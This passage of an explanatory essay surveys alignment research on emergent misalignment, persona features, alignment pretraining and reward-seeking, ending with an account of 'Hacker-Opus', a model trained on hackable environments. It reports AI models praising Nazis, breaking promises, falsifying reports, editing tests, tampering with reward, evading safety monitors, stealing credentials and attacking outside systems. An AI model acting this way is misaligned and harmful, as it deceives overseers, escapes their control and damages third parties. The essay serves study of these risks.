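The illustration follows a real experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts when asked questions that had nothing to do with programming. This is emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, rising to 65% when the researchers reworded the prompts to resemble programming tasks.

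Two control datasets used similar requests. In one, the answers contained secure code. In the other, the answers were the same insecure programs as before, but the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting them, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned.

The second control is more telling because a grader that looked only at the code would give both insecure datasets the same score. The difference has to come from what the code and the request together imply about whoever wrote the code, which is also the mixture's explanation.

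The control result did not fully hold up when Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1. The model again gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions were wrapped in a note about preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapping, so the note alone did not cause the misalignment. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%. By the arithmetic above, training on requested insecure code should change nothing, which does not match the GPT-4.1 result.

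The jump from 20% to 65% is also hard to explain with a mixture in which each character has one fixed probability. If fine-tuning had only made a malicious Assistant more likely, the Assistant should be about as malicious on one topic as on another. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which depend on cues in the prompt. That is plausible, but it makes the persona account less useful for predicting where misbehaviour will appear.

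Betley and colleagues published a version of their study in *Nature* in 2026, and other groups have reproduced the basic effect many times. Turner and colleagues found it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. In a 14-billion-parameter model, they found that up to 40% of answers were misaligned, while 99% were coherent.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or cutoff substantially shifts the measured rate for the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports inducing misalignment with narrow data, but finds it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of that data.

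### Old birds and a favourite composer

If the persona account is right, narrow training should also be able to cause broad changes unrelated to misconduct. In follow-up work, researchers trained a model to call birds by their 19th-century names, such as "brown titlark" for the American pipit. The model then behaved in other ways as if it were the 19th century. For example, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889.

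The bird names contain nothing harmful, so weakened safety training can't explain the result. Marks and colleagues say the examples raise the probability that the Assistant belongs to the 19th century. But the model may instead have learned to continue its prompts as if they came from an old book. The same mathematics applies to a mixture of document types as to a mixture of characters, so the result is stronger evidence for the mixture than for personas in particular.

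Another experiment by Betley and colleagues points more clearly to a character. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Each answer was harmless on its own, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions required the same unusual answer format. Dubiński and colleagues report that, with this format, models trained on the data gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions. Without it, they behaved normally. Together, the 90 answers fit only Hitler, and the model filled in the rest of his character from what it had learned in pretraining.

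### Persona features

Researchers inferred characters from behaviour in these experiments. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for characters inside the network. They had access to GPT-4o's internals because they work at OpenAI.

They first tested whether the behavioural result held more widely, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 examples for each. Wrong advice on any of these subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice didn't. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training was about as susceptible, which is further evidence that the effect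 isn't just safety training wearing off.

As a network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites such a list as a sum of a few directions from a large stock. Each direction is called a feature, and many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They then measured which features became more active after the harmful fine-tuning and picked out 1,000 candidates. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they steered the model:

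new activations = old activations + (strength × the feature's direction).

Adding any one of ten features made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. Wang and colleagues call the one with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it activates mostly on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also activates on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training) that tell the model to play a character. Several of the other features activate on sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice.

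The toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the group examined. It also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though those models still scored zero for misalignment on the ordinary test.

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with graders that rewarded wrong answers. Broad misalignment still appeared, even though a reward carries much less information than a written answer to copy. They take this as a sign that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. The written reasoning of some of these models included references to taking on a different character, in one case a "bad boy persona".

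A feature discovered by comparing models before and after they go wrong might only describe the change. Steering partly addresses this worry by showing that the feature can produce the behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further by extracting its persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing them with random directions as a control. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Steering well-aligned models with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

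If the old Assistant is still available in the network, it should also be easy to bring back. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o after the insecure-code training and trained it on good examples for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Misalignment fell to 0.1% with secure code and to 0.5% with correct health advice, which is unrelated to the original fault. *An Emergent Mirage* reports a similarly fast recovery but attributes most of it to differences in response length. Once the lengths were evened out, the models could be pushed into misalignment and back repeatedly. The paper also found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment. The steering results are hard to explain without something like a persona feature, but quick recovery now looks like weak evidence for the persona account.

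### Why the broad lesson is the easy one

A model could fit the insecure-code data just as well by learning only to write insecure Python. The examples don't rule out this narrow solution, just as the cow pictures didn't rule out a rule about cows, so which solution the model learns depends on inductive bias. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which showed that the broad and narrow solutions correspond to different directions inside the network and that the model learns the broad one by default during fine-tuning.

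According to the persona account, the network favours the broad solution because it can get there by making an existing character more likely. The narrow solution requires the same change plus an exception for every subject other than Python, and no training example rewards that exception.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule on one dataset. They found no strong run that fitted the data equally well and remained better aligned elsewhere. They also used the network's activations on the test questions, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This worked even with activations from the pretrained model, before it had become a chatbot. One would expect such a result if pretraining determines how later training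 generalises.

Changing the pretraining has had more mixed results. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) built an artificial world in which each task had a normal and a misaligned version, and varied how much of the misaligned version the model saw in pretraining. It then trained the model for eight steps to misbehave on a single task. The pretraining mix made little difference to how far the misbehaviour spread when that task was easy, but when it was hard, the spread increased with the misaligned share, from about 0.20 to 0.37 relative to the change on the trained task.

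Fine-tuning may do more than change the characters' probabilities. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether the model also becomes worse at keeping its characters distinct. The paper proposes training on harmful data while holding the answers of the model's other characters fixed. If the Assistant still became harmful, the change in probabilities would be enough to explain it.

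### Changing what the model reads about AI

Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although no training example had shown it doing so. If statements about an AI can change how a model plays that AI, then what people have written about AI, including stories about HAL 9000 and the Terminator, may affect how models play the Assistant.

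In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens each. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

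The test consisted of 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The researchers generated synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions held back |
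|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is the most important result because it was measured on the held-back questions, which had no documents written for them. The fall from 45% to 9% could partly reflect the model learning the answers, since there were thousands of documents for each question. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding stories of misbehaving AIs had no effect on the held-back questions. Removing discussion of AI did help, but the filter removed neutral discussion as well as negative portrayals, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the negative ones.

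Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, followed by preference training. Differences from pretraining remained afterwards. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model whose pretraining data included examples of well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text.

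After the same later training, the model pretrained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs was better aligned than the model pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The simple mixture predicts the opposite, because the extra documents should have made the misaligned character more likely before the later training began. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that malign descriptions of AI lead to a more malign assistant. This is true of some versions in which the documents came near the end of pretraining, but not of the main one.

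The timing of the good documents made only a small difference. After the later training, a model that had seen them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that had seen them only in the final 1% of pretraining. Developers could therefore apply the method to an existing base model. The result also suggests that these documents work because of what they describe, and that they needn't come early.

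The study has other limits. The models picked between two written options, which is very different from acting. Each version was trained only once and was much smaller than current models. Adding the good documents lowered scores on standard tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The later training included no reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The good documents also failed to protect the models against emergent misalignment, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped that a well-established good character would be hard to change.

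### Behaviour that no character had

The boat-racing agent and the coin agent learned from no text, so characters learned from text can't explain their behaviour. Marks and colleagues raise the same difficulty with a stronger example. Programs that began with random parameters have learned to play chess, shogi and Go better than any human, through reinforcement learning and without any human games. Any goal-directed behaviour those programs have didn't come from a persona. A language model given enough reinforcement learning might likewise acquire goals that belong to none of its characters. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *the persona selection model* emphasises this possibility, citing a scenario in which reinforcement learning comes to use more computing power than pretraining.

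Later training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has. The evidence Marks and colleagues cite for this is mixed. In one study, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text, but in another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire a new ability.

The second part of the argument is better. A pretrained network can already produce many kinds of goal-directed behaviour by simulating people with different goals. Nearly all later training consists of conversations in which someone responds as a helpful expert might. Training can fit these conversations more easily by adapting an existing character than by building a new source of goals from nothing. This is an argument from inductive bias, and it holds only while some character could plausibly have done what training rewards. Marks and colleagues think it might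 fail for a model trained to run hundreds of factories directly, or to work with data from industrial sensors.

They also observe that later training grew substantially during 2025, but the persona model has not become a worse guide to how assistants behave. They call this an intuitive impression, and it comes from people who find the model useful.

Some evidence suggests that later training does more than select a character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin, and had the model continue the user's words. Heads meant a task the model tends to prefer, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the pretrained model behind it typically gave each about an even chance. Later training had therefore changed what the model wrote for the user, not only what it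 wrote as the Assistant. The Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or the network as a whole may have acquired preferences, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

A model could deceive people without simulating a deceiver. In an example from the same authors, a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Developers train it to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, Bob is telling the truth as he knows it, so checking each character for dishonesty would find none. Reinforcement learning could strengthen this kind of switching for any goal it served, and a model might then misbehave only on tasks that seem to be graded.

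Marks and colleagues compare Claude Haiku 4.5 to an actor with inconsistent stage directions when it contradicts itself over whether 3 + 5 = 8, much as it did over 5 + 8 in Murray and colleagues' study. That comparison may be right, but if human-like behaviour counts as evidence for the persona model and strange behaviour counts as a faulty performance, few observations could count against the persona model. Murray and colleagues' explanation is that separate chunks of training data taught conflicting habits. This is easier to test, because someone can remove a chunk and train again.

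Reinforcement learning and pretraining also influence each other over time, because people write about what chatbots do and later models are pretrained on that writing. If reinforcement learning produces a habit that no person or fictional machine ever had, and enough people describe it online, the next model will learn about an AI that behaves that way. It may then associate the habit with the Assistant, which is also an AI.

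## Does a model trained on reward come to pursue reward?

People have written a lot about AI systems that pursue reward, so a language model has usually been trained on such text before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning then makes reward one of the model's goals. This matters because a model that behaves well only to get a high score may behave differently when it predicts that it won't be graded.

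### Reward as a cause

Training increases a model's reward, but it doesn't follow that the model tries to increase its reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Alex Turner (2022) for the point that a model can consistently earn high reward without reasoning about reward or even representing it.

Turner bases his argument on the role of reward in the policy gradient, which is to set the size and direction of a change to the parameters. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the rubbish going in, such as recognising a crisp packet and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't computing anything about the button, the press can't strengthen computations about it. The robot may later discover what the button does. By then it is good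 at clearing rubbish, and if it aims to clear rubbish, it has no reason to accept a change that would make it pursue button presses instead.

This doesn't contradict the textbook theorems guaranteeing that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward, because those theorems assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. If people learned like that, they would all eventually take up any drug that was pleasant enough, however far they had to travel to get it. Real agents explore far less, and one that never tries to seize its reward button never gets rewarded for doing so.

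The argument's weak point is its assumption about what the model computes early in training. A robot that starts with random parameters has no concept of reward for training to strengthen, but a language model begins reinforcement learning already able to reason about tests and graders. If that reasoning leads to a high score, the policy gradient strengthens it. Turner has since accepted this and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning alone won't produce a model whose main aim is the reward signal.

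### The argument from selection

Writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris reason from the result of training rather than its mechanism. They argue that we should expect an AI to have motives that produce behaviour that makes training keep those motives. One such motive is to find out what the grader rewards and do it. Højmark and colleagues, drawing on Joe Carlsmith and others, argue that this strategy earns high reward under almost any reward function.

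Suppose that the grader rewards exactly what the developers want in 97 of 100 training tasks and is faulty in the other three. A very capable model that always does what the developers want earns a reward of 1 on each of the 97 tasks and nothing on the other three, for an average of 0.97. A model with one fixed trick, such as editing the test file, might also succeed on one of the faulty tasks and average 0.98. A model that works out what each grader checks could earn the full reward on all 100 and average 1.00, an advantage of two or three per cent over the others. A smaller advantage was enough to make most of the difference to the coin agent's behaviour when researchers moved the coin in 2% of its levels.

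On the 97 sound tasks, selection can't favour the third model over the first, because both earn full reward. Turner's side can add that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward in training, and a finished task usually accompanies it. So the selection argument is strong only to the extent that graders reward something other than what developers want, and that the graders' faults are too varied for a few tricks to cover. As with any other exploit, the reasoning about graders must also occur before selection can favour it.

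But training with flawless graders wouldn't remove reward-seeking that a model already had. Engineers usually correct a bad proxy by adding training situations where following it gives the wrong answer, as they did by moving the coin. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward also gives the right answer in those situations, so it never loses reward because of its motive.

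*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the Redwood post, acknowledges that the framework omits what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives. This is a sizeable gap, because a model that thinks at length about what it is doing might end up with motives that one would not have predicted from either selection or its starting habits.

### Approval for itself, or as a means

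A model might want a grader's approval for its own sake, or because approval helps it get something else. Researchers call the first kind of reward-seeking terminal and the second instrumental. For example, two models could give identical honest answers in a test because both expect the grader to reward honesty, even though one wants the high score itself and the other wants developers to release it unchanged so that it can later pursue some aim of its own.

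The two models would behave differently if both learned that no grader could affect them any more. The first would still pursue high scores, but the second would no longer have a reason to be honest. This is why many researchers find the instrumental kind more alarming, and why *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that the same behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use.

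Højmark and colleagues count both kinds as reward-seeking, and they include monitors that watch the model while it is in use among the graders. In their account, a model can seek reward to a greater or lesser degree, and can do so on some kinds of input but not others.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

A reward-seeking model should change its behaviour when its beliefs about its grader change, whereas a model that acts only from habit should behave much the same. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI designed the Højmark study around this difference.

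Models distrust statements of the grader's preferences in a prompt. In one trial, GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on synthetic documents instead, such as invented news articles, memos and academic papers, which treated a false claim as common knowledge. About 4,600 documents conveyed each claim. They described what various parties wanted but never showed an AI acting on this information, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

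The claims concerned matters of taste in Python programming, for instance whether to build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an ordinary loop. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Then

grader gap = (share of answers with comprehensions in the first copy) − (share of answers with comprehensions in the second copy).

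The experiment needs two parties who want opposite things. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues taught models about one party at a time, and the results were useless. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. In the same way, a model whose only goal was to help its users might copy the grader's taste on the assumption that users shared it, unless it had learned that users want the opposite.

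The gap measures how much more often the model follows the grader than it follows users. Suppose it follows the grader in a share g of its answers, follows users in a share u, and otherwise writes comprehensions at its habitual rate b. The first copy uses comprehensions with probability g + (1 − g − u) × b, and the second with probability u + (1 − g − u) × b. The difference is g − u, so a fixed habit can't produce a gap, however strong it is. With g = 0.5, u = 0.2 and b = 0.9, the two rates are 77% and 47%, and the gap is 30 points. But the gap doesn't show how large g and u are separately. It would also be 30 points if the model followed the grader in 30% of answers and never followed users.

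When averaging over several features, Højmark and colleagues use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the raw rates p. A feature that already appears in 98% of answers can rise by only 2 percentage points, so raw rates would make even a strong influence look weak. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 98% to 99.5% counts about the same as a rise from 50% to 80%, because each multiplies the odds by about four.

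To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps correctly pointed to the favoured party in all three. In three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame this on that version's training. They note that the original model already leaned towards the grader and that the training moved it towards users. That is plausible, but it means the method can miss a fairly weak preference.

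### The o3 checkpoints

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or copies of a model saved at different points in training, from the reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to make o3 more capable, before any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 versions of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six possible pairs of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law) and two directions. They tested every version on 14 sets of coding tasks.

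The average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the grader was paired with the users, the leadership or the law. The gaps in pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to graders rather than to authorities in general. Højmark and colleagues put the probability that the average gap rose at 1.000 for every pairing with the grader, but that figure accounts only for sampling error in the tests, so a second training run might not show the same rise. The evidence for a rise was mixed in two of the four main sets of tasks, including the most realistic one.

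A preference about loops harms nobody, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish. The models broke the promise this often:

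| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it had trained on any of these documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate close to 87%. The documents about a grader that rewards finishing therefore hardly changed its behaviour, while the opposite documents made it honest. One explanation is that it already assumed that finishing was what counted. In one case, the model recalled in its written reasoning that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure, but decided that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, then made the promise and broke it.

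The test resembled the situations in the synthetic documents, which may have helped the model apply what it had learned. In a second test, where the model faced penalties unless it falsified figures in a regulatory report, the gap was also small early in training and large later.

### Two models that had learned to cheat

If reward-seeking and reward hacking are related, models that have learned to cheat should show larger gaps. Redwood Research supplied two such models, which it had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks until they edited the tests instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues had no part in that training. For the choice between comprehensions and loops on short Python problems, the average gap in favour of the grader changed as follows:

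| Model | Before training to cheat | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The experiment suggests that gpt-oss-120b had learned something more general about satisfying graders than a habit of tampering with test files. Such a habit wouldn't explain why the model became so much more willing to change its style for a grader. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests, and nobody had rewarded these models for a style of writing lists.

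The effect in Kimi K2.5 is much weaker. Redwood already had the impression that this model had internalised its training less and reasoned less openly about reward. The measurement agrees with that independent judgement, but two models are a very small sample. The effect may also be weaker because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, and Kimi K2.5 comes from another company.

### How far to trust the measurement

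The study's other weaknesses mostly concern the fine-tuning, which produces a new model. The researchers have to assume that it changed only the beliefs they meant to change, and they did not broadly compare the models before and after on unrelated prompts. They also had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably. Even then, some models could state the grader's preference when asked but failed to recall it during a task. If someone applied the method to a new model and found no gap, it would be hard to tell whether the model wasn't reward-seeking or had failed to learn or recall what the documents said.

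These problems affect the size of the gap at any single checkpoint more than the rise across checkpoints. If the documents about graders were more persuasive than those about users, for example, they should have been so at every checkpoint. Later checkpoints might have absorbed documents better, or had more chances to recall them in longer reasoning, but Højmark and colleagues checked and found that neither explains the result. I would not rely on the exact number of points, but the growth of the grader's influence during this run looks real, at least on short programming tasks.

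### What models write about their graders

Models also reason openly about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a late o3 checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model decided to satisfy the grader and answered 4.

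In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI had already traced such reasoning through the same training run. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the task's story, as a player in a tabletop game might use knowledge that their character doesn't have. Metagaming became more common during the run, in tests of both ability and alignment. On the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no alignment training. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. OpenAI has seen similar increases in more recent runs.

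Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training tasks over this period, so the model can't have learned to think about graders mainly by exploiting broken ones. The selection argument can still hold if guessing what a grader checks also helps with honest work, as reading the marking scheme helps students. OpenAI also found no sign of a villainous persona like the ones in emergent misalignment, even when the model did something it shouldn't. That counts against the idea that it had simply switched to a bad character, though a model could still have learned from its pretraining text that AIs care about reward.

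The released o3 had been through safety training as well, which had very uneven effects:

| Test | Attempts with metagaming, before → after | Attempts with misaligned actions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a regulated process, with pressure to falsify the figures | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Answering questions when a high score would block the model's release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

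The first row looks like a success, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for the right reasons or learned to stop writing down its reasoning about graders. In a third test, which gave the model an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

Written reasoning can leave things out. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of attempts but took actions aimed at a grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of attempts, the model took such actions without mentioning a grader. They also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing the internal representation of a grader in Claude Fable 5 changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is better evidence than written reasoning because it shows that the representation affected what the model did.

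### Habits or goals?

Most of this evidence comes from tests and training runs, whereas most people use these models for ordinary work. One critic who uses leading models daily argues that their everyday misbehaviour mostly looks like a set of leftover habits rather than the pursuit of any goal.

The critic tells them apart by removing the reason for the behaviour and seeing whether it stops. Many chatbots overuse certain phrases, presumably because some grader once scored them well. If a user says the phrases are irritating, the chatbot will agree, explain perceptively why, and use another one in the next paragraph. A model pursuing the user's approval would have changed its style. Højmark and colleagues accept that reward hacking can also be a habit of this sort. For example, a model might always skip difficult tests without any reasoning about reward.

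Habits can't explain the grader gaps, because a fixed habit would affect a model's behaviour equally under every grader. The critic agrees that models adapt to their beliefs about graders in some settings, but claims they do so mainly when a task looks like a training exercise, with a clear goal and a score at the end. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. Yet the critic has hardly ever seen that model cheat in everyday programming. If it sought a grader's approval everywhere, it would waste a lot of effort looking for graders that don't exist, and few people would pay for it.

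In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The critic describes this as hacking to cheat in an exam. METR investigated independently and, in its report of 26 August, judged that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked rather than stealing the answer key. Repeating a fixed trick would hardly have been enough for such an attack, so the incident fits the critic's picture of flexible pursuit in test-like settings. It also shows how much harm such pursuit can do outside them.

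Other users dispute the description of everyday work. Some who leave agents running for hours on hard programming tasks report that the agents cheat fairly regularly. The critic mostly works in short exchanges and corrects the model along the way, so cheating may depend on the length of the task and the lack of supervision rather than on whether the task looks like an exercise. These are all personal impressions, and people who use the models differently could easily all be right about their own experience.

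A subtler reply is that ordinary helpfulness may also come from graders. Developers can have another model score an answer against a long list of criteria, such as whether a software design is clear and easy to maintain. Such a grader's scores are hard to predict, and the best way to satisfy it may be to do what the user wants. A reward-seeking model could then look well behaved in everyday use. And if training keeps adding more complicated habits that respond to more details of the situation, it may become hard to tell whether a model is acting from habit or pursuing reward.

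Since Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking separately for each kind of input, little in their study contradicts the critic. The disagreement is over how much of models' behaviour is reward-seeking, and nobody has measured that for ordinary use.

### Results that would settle it

The most direct evidence on ordinary use would come from repeating the grader-gap experiment on everyday requests, separately varying whether the task looks graded and how long the model works unsupervised. If the gap disappeared whenever the task didn't look graded, however long it was, the critic would be largely right. A large gap in casual conversation would suggest that the model pursues approval much more generally.

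Running the same experiment on the released o3 would help explain the fall in falsified reports. If the model stayed honest after learning that graders reward falsification, safety training would have done more than teach it what graders reward. If it went back to falsifying, the improvement would have depended on its beliefs about the grader.

To separate terminal from instrumental reward-seeking, researchers would have to vary whether the model believes the grader has any power over its future. They could teach two copies of the model that a grader rewards honesty, but teach only one that the grader's scores affect later training or release. If the model is a terminal reward-seeker, which wants approval for its own sake, both copies should be equally honest. An instrumental reward-seeker should be less honest in the copy that wasn't taught that the scores have consequences.

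Turner's claim needs a stricter test than any of these, because it is about the reward signal, not about pleasing graders in general. The model would have to choose between finishing a task without reward and getting the reward without finishing the task. Turner would count the prediction as failed if a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and not instructed to maximise reward, took the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and interfered with the reward process to get it. The experiments did not give the o3 checkpoints this choice, so none of them has met that standard.

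A model that appears to pursue reward might have learned the behaviour from its pretraining text. To test this, researchers could pretrain one model with discussion of AI and another without it, much as Tice and colleagues did, then give both the same reinforcement learning. If only the first came to pursue reward, the idea would have come from pretraining, and reinforcement learning would have strengthened it. If both did, reinforcement learning could produce the goal without that text.

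## How far does trained misbehaviour spread?

A model that has learned to cheat on programming tests might do nothing else wrong, or it might misbehave more broadly, as models with emergent misalignment do. It might also misbehave only when a task shares some feature with its training, such as a visible grader. This last kind of model is hard to catch, because it will pass a safety test that lacks the feature.

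The four views make different predictions about how a model trained to cheat would handle three new tasks: a programming problem with an unfamiliar loophole, a medical question with a visible grader that rewards a harmful answer, and a request for advice that nobody scores. If the objective matters most, the model should misbehave on the first two, where misbehaviour raises its score, and give good advice on the third. If reinforcement learning matters most, it should cheat on the programming problem as long as its practised tactics still work, but it has no particular reason to give the harmful medical answer. On the pretraining view, it should misbehave on all three tasks if training has turned the Assistant into a worse character. On the generalisation view, its behaviour depends on the rest of the training data.

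### Hacker-Opus

In August 2026, a team at Anthropic described an experiment at close to production scale. The team used reinforcement learning to train an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 of the company's own training environments, all of them known to be hackable. The team considers the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible picture of what a real training run might produce if Anthropic made no serious effort to prevent or detect reward hacking.

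Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training, and in simulated tests it broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, which copied an incident reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, the prompt said that the internet connection was real and that everything outside the exercise was off limits. Hacker-Opus described an outside system as real and then attacked it. In another simulation, it went ahead with an attack after finding notes from an earlier agent that had considered one and stopped for ethical reasons. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Its written reasoning put strong emphasis on pleasing the grader or scoring well.

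The starting snapshot never carried out an unauthorised attack in these simulations.

Hacker-Opus looked aligned when there was no clear grader or when bad behaviour would not have earned a higher reward. The team found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research, attempts to gain reward beyond the current episode, or emergent misalignment. When the team used the model to watch for reward hacking, it didn't hide hacking by copies of itself. It reportedly refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but complied when the team said they would grade the answer and made the grader clearly visible.

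Hacker-Opus's misbehaviour went far beyond cheating on tests, so it had learned more than a set of tricks. But it misbehaved only where that might be rewarded, so its character hadn't changed generally either. The objective view predicts this pattern. Someone who emphasises generalisation would add that a grader was the only thing all 80 environments were certain to share.

The comparison with the starting snapshot is good evidence that the extra training caused the attacks. It can't show that reward hacking was the harmful part of that training, because Hacker-Opus had also had much more reinforcement learning of every kind. Training another copy for just as long on repaired versions of the same environments would separate the effect of reward hacking from the effect of more training. The team concludes only that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent incidents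 in which AI models attacked real systems.

### Cheating that stayed close to home

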